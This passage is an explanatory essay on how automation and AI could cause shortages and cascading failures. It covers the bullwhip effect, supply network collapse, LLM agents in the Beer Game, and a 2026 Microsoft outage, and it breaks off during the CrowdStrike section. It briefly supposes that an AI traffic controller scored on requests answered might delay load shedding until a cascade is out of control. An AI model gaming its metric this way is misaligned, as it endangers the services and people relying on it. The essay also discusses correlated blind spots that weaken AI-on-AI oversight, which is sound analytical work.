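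Var(orders) / Var(sales) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of four weeks and an eight-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If sales rise by ten crates in one week, the shop orders fifteen extra crates, ten to replace what it sold and five to meet its higher target. Eight weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it orders five fewer than usual.

Suppose the wholesaler forecasts from the shop's orders in the same way, and the factory forecasts from the wholesaler's. The ratios multiply across the three stages, so the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2.5³, or about 15.6, times that of customer sales. The standard deviation is at least about four times as large.

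The result assumes that every stage uses this ordering rule with a fixed lead time and can return excess stock free of charge. Free returns are unrealistic, but *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen and colleagues, reports simulations in which this assumption made little difference. The single-stage ratio is exact when the target is a plain multiple of average sales, but it becomes a lower bound when the shop adds a safety margin based on its recent forecast errors. The ratio is smaller if a busy week tends to follow another busy week. In *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, Michna (2014) later derived the formula for such linked sales as an equality and disagreed with some conclusions Chen and colleagues drew from it.

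Automation can raise or lower the ratio. Software that speeds up ordering and delivery lowers it by shortening the lead time, L, while software that reacts to the latest data raises it by shortening the averaging period, p. With a lead time of four weeks and an average over two weeks, the ratio is 13. Averaging over sixteen weeks lowers it to about 1.6 but makes the shop slower to notice a lasting change in what people buy.

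Forecasting makes orders swing, but so do buyers who wait until they can order a full batch and promotions that bunch purchases together. The most worrying cause in an emergency is rationing. Buyers who expect a supplier to share out scarce goods in proportion to orders will ask for more than they need, so the supplier no longer knows how much anyone wants.

Large swings in orders raise costs and mean each company needs more stock to serve its customers equally well, but they don't necessarily cause shortages. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja (2004) question whether supply chains are always better off when companies damp the swings. The danger arises when a company has cut its stock to match smooth sales and then receives orders that vary widely.

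### How a supply network can collapse

The bullwhip effect concerns a single chain, but most products need several inputs, each with its own suppliers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) showed that production in such a network can collapse abruptly when supply relationships become slightly less reliable.

In their model, a firm needs m different essential inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Any one supply relationship works with probability x. It might fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misunderstanding about the specification. If r is the probability that a supplier is itself able to produce, the chance of getting an input from that supplier is xr. All n suppliers of that input let the firm down with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm needs at least one working supplier for every input, so it can produce with probability:

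R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

The suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way, so the same formula applies at each layer of production. The calculation starts from r = 1 at the bottom layer, where firms use generic materials that anyone can sell them. The table shows the share of firms able to produce when each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each input.

| Probability that a relationship works | One layer | Five layers | Ten layers | Very many layers |
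|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 74% | 42% | 0% |

In a supply network with very many layers, a fall in x from 0.90 to 0.85 stops about a tenth of production, and a further fall to 0.80 stops all of it. The share of firms that can produce drops suddenly from 79% to zero at x = 27/32, or about 0.84. The decline is much more gradual in networks with only a few layers, so the sudden collapse would occur in long chains of customised parts, such as those behind an airliner, but not in a network of bakeries and local mills.

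Backup suppliers make production much more reliable in this model. If each relationship works 95% of the time and firms have two suppliers for each input, more than 99% of firms can produce, however many layers there are. If every firm drops its second supplier to save money, a product with five layers needs 62 separate relationships to work at once. The chance of that is 0.95⁶², or about 4%. Inventory also helps, because a firm with stock does not need its suppliers to deliver today, which in effect shortens the chain.

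Elliott and colleagues compare firms that each decide how much to spend on their own supply relationships with a planner who decides for all of them. The planner never settles near the threshold, because a little more spending there greatly increases output. A single firm has less reason to spend more, because it bears the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for a range of costs and profits, the firms' choices leave the network exactly at the threshold. The network then copes well with scattered failures, since no single firm matters much, but a small shock to all relationships at once makes it collapse. The paper's examples of such a shock include tighter credit and the Covid-19 pandemic. Purchasing software that many firms used to trim their suppliers would have a similar effect, although nobody has documented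 such a case.

Real firms can ration, redesign a product or pay a new supplier to start quickly, whereas firms in the model either produce normally or not at all. A collapse would become a national disaster only if it hit something people cannot do without, such as food or medicine, and outlasted both the remaining stocks and these measures.

### What automation did in real disruptions

The best-known failure of automated planning began in 2000, when Nike started using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies and ended up with too many of some shoes and too few of others. In February 2001, Nike told investors that the problems had cost it about $100 million in sales. i2 blamed the way Nike had customised and introduced the software. Either way, automation contributed directly, because the factories made shoes to match bad forecasts. But this was conventional software rather than machine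 learning, and the harm was financial.

In spring 2020, buying patterns were unlike anything in the data used to train machine-learning forecasting models. MIT Technology Review reported that May that an Indian supplier of sauces and condiments had its automated stock system break down when customers began ordering in bulk. The forecasts the company used to decide what to reorder no longer matched what was selling. The system had been tuned to the wrong disturbances. It is hard to say how much such models added to that year's shortages, because people also predicted demand for flour and toilet paper badly, and closed factories and sudden hoarding would have emptied shelves without any software.

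A more recent stoppage affected other companies far more. In September 2025, a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover halted the carmaker's production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The attack was deliberate, and there is no sign that AI planning contributed to the damage, but the case shows how far a stoppage can spread when a factory cannot run without its computers and its suppliers have nobody else to sell to.

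None of these cases came close to threatening lives. Nike's error would have done so only if it had involved a product like insulin. The evidence that AI could cause dangerous shortages therefore comes mostly from simulations.

### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

Management schools have used the Beer Game since the 1960s to teach the bullwhip effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. They pay for holding stock and for failing to fill orders. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

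In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their results with those of more than 100 Georgia Institute of Technology students who had played under the same conditions. Teams of GPT-4o mini, an older model, ran up costs about twice as high as the students'. Teams of newer models did better, with GPT-5 mini cutting costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, by 77%. With a spending limit and shared information, the best team's costs were 80% lower than the students'.

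The averages hide a lot of variation. Long and colleagues ran each team 30 times with identical customers and identical instructions:

| Team | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

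If GPT-5 mini's average cost was a third below the students' average, its worst run must have cost more than a typical student team's. Orders varied little from run to run at the retailer but much more at the distributor and factory, and the variation grew as the weeks went by. Long and colleagues call this pattern "agent bullwhip", and it appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, steady sales produce steady orders, so these swings came from the agents' own inconsistency.

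The swings remained when Long and colleagues asked the model for the same decision 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer. Capping each agent's spending worked better. For Qwen-3 4B, it lowered the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. The extra training in the table, which let all four agents learn from one another's results, worked better still. When the researchers instead trained each agent separately on its own costs, the team did worse than with no extra training, because a single company's costs are an incomplete objective for a supply chain.

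Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results on stability in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They ran the game with DeepSeek and GPT models and random customer demand. The bullwhip effect appeared in every team that used a single type of model, with order variance growing by 74% to 82%. But the median variance of the models' orders was between 12 and 23, compared with about 20 and 31 in two earlier studies of people. A simple rule that adjusted stock to recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, a small pilot study of a simulated production line, also found that ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule.

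Most of the more capable models still do no better than simple rules. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 models on buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Customers who received too little gradually ordered less, and the records did not show sales lost when walk-in shoppers found an empty shelf. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed rule that ordered enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749 per quarter, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for a scripted version of expert practice.

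The main mistake was buying too little. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined closely bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule, and runs with smaller purchases also earned less. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row but kept its orders low, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. The models also rarely acted when customers began ordering less. They connected falling orders to their own short deliveries in 21% of the quarters where this was happening, and in only 4% did they also promptly protect all their customers.

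These agents lost both resilience and profit when they ran down their stock, whereas the theory of optimisation predicts that an efficient cost-cutter would sacrifice resilience for profit. A company watching its profits would therefore have a better chance of noticing the problem. The study is limited because it comes from a company that builds such agents, had no human players, and used a simulated wholesaler.

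### Can better forecasts and shared data prevent shortages?

Many supply-chain specialists expect AI to make shortages rarer. In *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management*, an article hosted on Microsoft's website, Menache, Pathuri and colleagues say that several decades of data-driven planning have lowered costs and improved customer service. David Simchi-Levi, a co-author of that article, also worked on the bullwhip formula and the 2026 Beer Game study. An earlier Beer Game article by the same team, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, said that advanced models "overcame the bullwhip effect". The 2026 study is more cautious about reliability, though it also shows that training and spending limits help. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced costs and order swings with an older model, GPT-4o, just by giving it better-structured instructions.

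Sharing data is well supported. If every stage in the earlier example could see what customers bought, the lead times would add up instead of the variance ratios multiplying. The total lead time would be 12 weeks, and the variance ratio after three stages would be 1 + 24/8 + 288/64 = 8.5, a little over half the previous figure of 15.6. Some amplification would remain, because each stage would still revise its target every week. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, letting agents see stock levels along the chain reduced order swings for all four types of single-model team. Long and colleagues cut costs by 7% to 25% for the newer models by showing every agent the current week's customer demand. When they added five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's demand alone.

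These gains apply mostly to ordinary conditions, and their effect in a crisis depends on how companies use them. In the ordering rule that Chen and colleagues studied, the safety margin is proportional to the typical forecast error, so a company that halves its errors can halve its safety stock without running out more often. This saves money in a normal year but leaves half as much in reserve for events that no model could have forecast. A company that improves its forecasts and keeps its stock is better off in both situations, but gives up part of the saving.

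The spending cap in the Beer Game involves a similar choice. Long and colleagues could set it at twice total customer demand because they knew demand in advance. A real company would have to guess. A cap set too high would not stop panic buying, and one set too low would prevent an agent from placing a large order in a real emergency.

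## How one failure spreads to others

When a system has no reserves left, the failure of one part soon disrupts the parts around it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually suffer a disaster that spreads this way, however well people run them.

### Normal accidents

Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver water because workers had left their valves shut after maintenance. A relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure in the reactor but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, so the operators assumed that it had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut the flow of emergency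 cooling water, and part of the core melted.

Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was interactively complex, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways that nobody had planned and that operators could not work out in time. It was also tightly coupled, so the trouble spread before they understood it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from a system's design, not because they happen often. A system needs both properties to be prone to them. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out problems.

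Perrow thought that better management could not solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, since nobody has time for a debate, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, since no drill fits an accident that nobody foresaw. Extra safety equipment may not help either. It adds parts that can interact, and it can tempt managers to run the system faster or staff to assume that someone else is watching. Perrow concluded that society should redesign the most dangerous of these systems or, failing that, give them up.

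### High-reliability organisations

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant were all complex and tightly coupled but had very good safety records. These organisations appeared to combine the two styles that Perrow considered incompatible. They kept a strict hierarchy for routine work, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Staff also reported small anomalies promptly and treated them as possible signs of a fault in the whole system.

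Both camps accept that complexity and tight coupling can produce accidents, but they disagree about whether an organisation can reliably prevent them. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation looked like high reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sounded as an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

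Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow gave no accident rate, so decades without a disaster may only mean that one has yet to happen. Roberts defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not, so an organisation that has a disaster no longer qualifies. Safe years are also weak evidence when accidents are rare. If a plant runs for 40 years without a major accident, we can say with 95% confidence only that its annual risk was below about 7%.

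A fairer test would rate systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then follow organisations that run similar systems in different ways. The results would count against Perrow if the practices the Berkeley group described made accidents from unforeseen combinations of faults much rarer, and kept doing so as the systems grew more complex. They would support him if the accident rate depended mainly on the design, or if safety equipment repeatedly contributed to accidents. Near misses would provide more data than disasters, and investigators could check whether good practice or luck had kept each one from becoming a disaster.

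### Failures that multiply

Perrow's theory does not say how far a failure will spread. A branching process, the simplest mathematical model of a cascade, treats failures like infections. Each failed part causes an average of r further failures, each of those causes another r, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

At r = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 the cascade may never stop by itself. The last column of the table assumes that the number of failures each part directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean r.

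| Further failures per failure, r | Expected total | Cascades that stop at one or two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% |

If r rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade becomes ten times as large, but an operator might not notice for a long time because more than half of all incidents would still involve only one or two parts. A few huge cascades would account for most of the increase. A log of small failures is therefore poor evidence that a large one is unlikely.

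In the model, r stays the same throughout a cascade. In practice, r may fall as operators isolate the damage, or rise as each loss weakens the remaining parts. The model also excludes common-mode failures.

### Survivors that take on too much

In load redistribution models, r might rise because the remaining parts take over the work of those that have failed. In a well-known 2002 version, Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai gave each part of a network a capacity somewhat above its normal load, then removed one part and recalculated the loads on the rest.

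Suppose ten servers share 800 requests a second equally, so each handles 80. Their limits are 82, 88, 95, 105, 120, 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 requests a second. Together they could handle 1,240, 55% more than they receive. Then the weakest server breaks down.

| Servers left | Requests for each | Limits of the servers that fail next | Cut in traffic that would stop the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
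| 9 | 88.9 | 88 | 1% |
| 8 | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| 7 | 114.3 | 105 | 8% |
| 6 | 133.3 | 120 and 130 | 10% |
| 4 | 200 | 140, 150, 160 and 170 | 30% |

One breakdown brings down all ten servers because the equal split sends too much traffic to the weaker machines, even though the nine survivors could have handled 1,158 requests between them. A router that divided the traffic in proportion to each server's limit would have kept every survivor at 69% of its capacity. The operators could also have turned some requests away, which engineers call load shedding. Refusing 1% of the traffic would have been enough at the start, but by the time four servers were left, the operators would have had to refuse 30%.

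This model assumes that an overloaded part fails immediately, but many machines slow down first and give operators some warning. It also assumes that demand stays fixed, although people often retry failed requests, which adds to the load. Electricity is harder to direct than web traffic because it divides among power lines according to physical laws, and the next overload may appear far from the original fault.

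### Networks that need each other

A failure can spread without overloading anything if two networks cannot work without each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how this happens in a model that *Nature* published the following year. Imagine power stations that need computer servers to control them, and servers that need the stations for electricity. Each station depends on one server, and that server depends on the same station. A part works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected group in its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

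1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. Other stations lose their connection to the main group and stop too.
3. The servers that relied on all these stations lose power.
4. Their loss cuts further servers off from the main group of servers, and those stop.
5. The stations that relied on these servers shut down, and the process repeats from step 2 until nothing more fails.

Let k be the average number of links per part within its own network, and p the share of stations that survive the initial failure. In very large random networks, the share x of each network that still works at the end satisfies:

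x = p × (1 − e^(−kx))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a part has a link to the main group. The formula for a single network is the same without the square. The square appears here because a part and its partner must both have such a link. With an average of four links, the results are:

| Stations that fail at first | Stations working at the end if they need no servers | Stations working at the end if they do |
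|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The damage to the interdependent pair grows steadily with the size of the initial failure until, between 38% and 40%, a slightly larger failure destroys everything. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that both networks collapse if their parts have fewer than about 2.45 links on average, whereas a single network holds together down to an average of one. A few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures but make an interdependent pair more fragile, partly because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion paper, gives an example in which one power station's failure blacks out more than half of the system.

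The standard real-world example is the blackout that hit almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003. It disrupted railways, hospitals, banks and telecommunications, and the partial loss of communications then made the grid harder to manage. The trouble began when electricity arced from a power line in Switzerland to a tree. Other lines took on that line's load and overloaded, and within half an hour Italy had lost its connections to its neighbours. The loss of communications therefore probably did not start the collapse, and the sequence fits load redistribution better than the model of interdependent networks.

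The model exaggerates the danger because every part in it fails as soon as its partner does. Hospitals have generators and many telephone masts have batteries, which give people time to make repairs. A section of a power grid can also sometimes keep running after it loses its connection to the rest. But the model leaves out overload, so it may understate the danger in a network already running close to its limits.

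### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

A cascading failure in November 2026 left most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, unable to reach their mailboxes for much of a day. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the fault was in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Microsoft investigated its own outage, so this explanation depends heavily on the company's account.

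Microsoft had introduced the underlying defect in July, in a fix written for these servers. Under certain loads, the defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource and work stalls. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Microsoft's load tests had missed the problem because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

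In the timeline below, the details of Microsoft's findings come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and the end time comes from IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | After a routing problem in the eastern US, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moves automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
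| 16:20 | During peak North American traffic, with nearly 14% of gateway capacity offline, the main outage begins |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that the problem is a shortage of working servers rather than a spike in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The worldwide disruption ends after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

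None of the conditions was unusual. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who first explained the outage, attributed the missing 14% of servers to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report cited planned maintenance. Microsoft said the gateway had enough spare capacity to cope with the reduction alone. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16% if traffic stays the same. The extra Teams traffic and the daily peak raised the load further, and the combination triggered the defect.

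As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management system automatically sent their users to servers that still worked. Lamanna said this happens often and normally makes the service resilient. This time, the extra traffic pushed the remaining servers towards the same defect. When North American capacity ran out, the system sent traffic to other regions, and the disruption spread there too. Lamanna said more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, though the final report gave that figure for servers in North America. If four-fifths of a group of servers fail and demand stays the same, each remaining server has to handle five times its usual load.

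Microsoft divides the gateway into partitions called capacity units, which should have contained the failure. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reported that there were thousands of these units, and that a "separate issue" that Lamanna did not describe prevented them from containing it. This omission is significant because working partitions might have kept the outage regional.

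Restarting was slow because each server came back to a backlog of requests, and some failed again. Mint (2026) reported that Microsoft's automated recovery tools were not designed for a failure this broad. The company's usual methods of undoing a change were also slow on one that was several months old. Engineers had to take servers out of use in groups, restart them, install a fix, restart them again and return them to service. Microsoft Teams recovered earlier because, unlike Exchange Online, it could move to another gateway.

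Perrow's supporters could call this a textbook normal accident. Several harmless conditions combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and two safety features, the Teams failover and the automatic rerouting, helped cause the damage. Supporters of the high-reliability view could point to the unrepresentative tests and to a remark in an internal memo that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". An organisation that treated small anomalies as warnings might have investigated those failures. Both readings are plausible, so the outage does little to settle the argument.

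Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes, so the case shows how a failure can cascade but is not an example of harm done by AI.

The outage affected more than 70 countries. In Britain, it disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer, and hospitals cancelled some operations. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, and some hospital staff kept working with paper records. A similar failure could become a national disaster if emergency dispatch or payments relied on the same gateway and had no manual fallback, or if repairs took weeks.

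### How AI controllers could damp or amplify a cascade

During the outage, Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, and the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across several tracking systems. The Korea Times reported in *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) that the company plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose faults and aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour.

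In the ten-server example, an AI controller that recognised the problem after the first breakdown could save the system by refusing 1% of the traffic. Human operators who recognised it only at the last stage would have to refuse 30%. Even an imperfect controller could be valuable in the branching model. If r is 0.99 and the controller prevents one in ten of the follow-on failures, r falls to 0.891 and the expected total drops from 100 to about 9. But near the threshold, small mistakes matter just as much. If the controller caused one extra failure for every hundred that occurred, r would reach 1 and the expected total would have no limit.

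Such mistakes could easily come from training on ordinary days. Rerouting traffic away from a broken server nearly always works, so a controller trained on Microsoft's normal operations would probably learn to do it quickly and often. It would have seen few or no cases in which rerouting spread the failure. If it were scored on the share of requests answered, it might also put off load shedding until the cascade was out of control, because each refused request would count against it.

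Several controllers can also interfere with each other. If two of them detect the same lightly loaded server and both send it their excess traffic, they may overload it and then both move the traffic somewhere else, even though each decision would be reasonable on its own. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how much traffic a controller may move at once, but that also slows its response to a real emergency.

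An AI controller is useless if it fails along with the system it is supposed to repair. Microsoft's Copilot assistant failed in the November outage, and IBTimes Australia listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the affected companies. If a controller relied on the failed gateway for its data or its connection to the servers, the controller and the gateway would depend on each other, as in the networks Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. The controller would need its own computing capacity and network connection, and engineers would still need a way to work without it.

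*Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) questioned Microsoft's plan because Meta and Amazon had already had serious incidents after AI agents malfunctioned or people used them recklessly. Those incidents are a reason for caution, but they don't show that an agent would make a cascade worse. The risk depends largely on what the agent is permitted to do. An agent that only helps with diagnosis can mislead engineers and waste their time, while one that controls traffic can spread the failure before anyone checks its reasoning.

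Some of the most useful protections against cascading failures don't rely on AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, partition gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. These measures would limit a cascade even if engineers and AI agents both misunderstood it.

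A good controller, like better forecasts, might lead its owner to cut spare capacity. Suppose the company with ten servers installed a router that divided traffic in proportion to each server's limit. It could then retire its two largest servers and still have capacity for 910 requests, more than the 800 it receives. But if any of the four largest remaining servers failed, the rest would have too little capacity for the traffic. Because the router divides traffic proportionally, every surviving server would exceed its limit at the same moment, leaving no time to shed load between failures.

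## How shared models and machine speed make failures simultaneous

Services can also fail together without one overloading or disabling another. Suppose a country has ten essential services, such as payments and ambulance dispatch, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The table compares outcomes when their failures are independent, when a tenth of each service's failures come from one AI model that all ten use, and when all the failures come from that model.

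| | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared model | All from a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of services down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one service down | 9.6% of the time | 8.7% | 1% |
| All ten down | 1 part in 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

Each service's record is the same in all three columns, so an inspector who checked the services one at a time would see no difference. Even the small overlap in the middle column leaves the country without any of the ten services for almost nine hours a year.

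Services that run the same model can all fail at once because they share its flaws. This is called common-mode failure, and the usual defences against cascades do little to stop it. Cutting the links between services doesn't help because the failure doesn't spread through them, and a backup that runs the same model fails too.

### Why everyone might choose the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal conditions, although people often assume it does harm only after an unexpected shock.

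In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. An evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, the average results are:

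| Method both firms use | Value of first hire | Value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own evaluators | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

The algorithm improves the first hire but worsens the second, because the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, whereas a separate evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if the rankings meet two conditions.

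The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. The incentive to adopt the same algorithm matters more for catastrophe than the size of this loss. Firms can have good reasons to do so even when it makes them worse off as a group, and any shock that makes the algorithm fail then hits all of them.

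### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models protects against common-mode failure only if they fail at different times. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that models from different developers may fail at the same time because they have similar training data or designs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike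 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can share more errors than random guessing would predict even if their failures are otherwise unrelated. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns scored 0.167. The least similar pairs scored 0.086, about half as much, but still shared more errors than chance would predict.

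Using models from different companies may not make their errors much less alike. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers, and the gap was smaller on harder questions. In a small study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different developers.

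Statisticians can convert such correlations into an effective number of independent opinions. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and a million would be worth only about 1.7. The five models in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

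Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome that surprises everyone counts as an error for everyone, but human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro tested older models and found no clear sign that their biases had spread to human forecasters, though the study was too small to rule this out.

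We cannot calculate how often all models fail together from the correlations between pairs of them. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter. All three might never fail on the same question, or they might do so on as many as a quarter of them. Chen measured the joint rate directly for 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and some of these universal "errors" may be faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes flawed questions on which nearly every model gave the same supposedly wrong answer because of the flaw.

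Shared blind spots are especially dangerous when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model that writes code and a model that reviews it each fail 40% of the time on the hardest tenth of tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. Each fails on 4.9% of tasks overall. If their failures were independent, a flaw would get past both on 0.24% of tasks. Because they struggle with the same tasks, the figure is 1.6%, nearly seven times as high. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently by people, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two replications with AI coding agents in 2026 also found substantial common-mode failure.

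All these studies gave every model the same task, but hospitals and banks rarely ask their models the same question at the same moment, so a shared weakness would normally produce scattered errors. The errors become simultaneous when something triggers the weakness everywhere, such as a software update, a change of date or a market crash.

### The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update for Windows computers running its Falcon software, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that more than 8 million machines began restarting over and over. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Each machine crashed because it had received the same file, not because the fault had spread from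 another computer.

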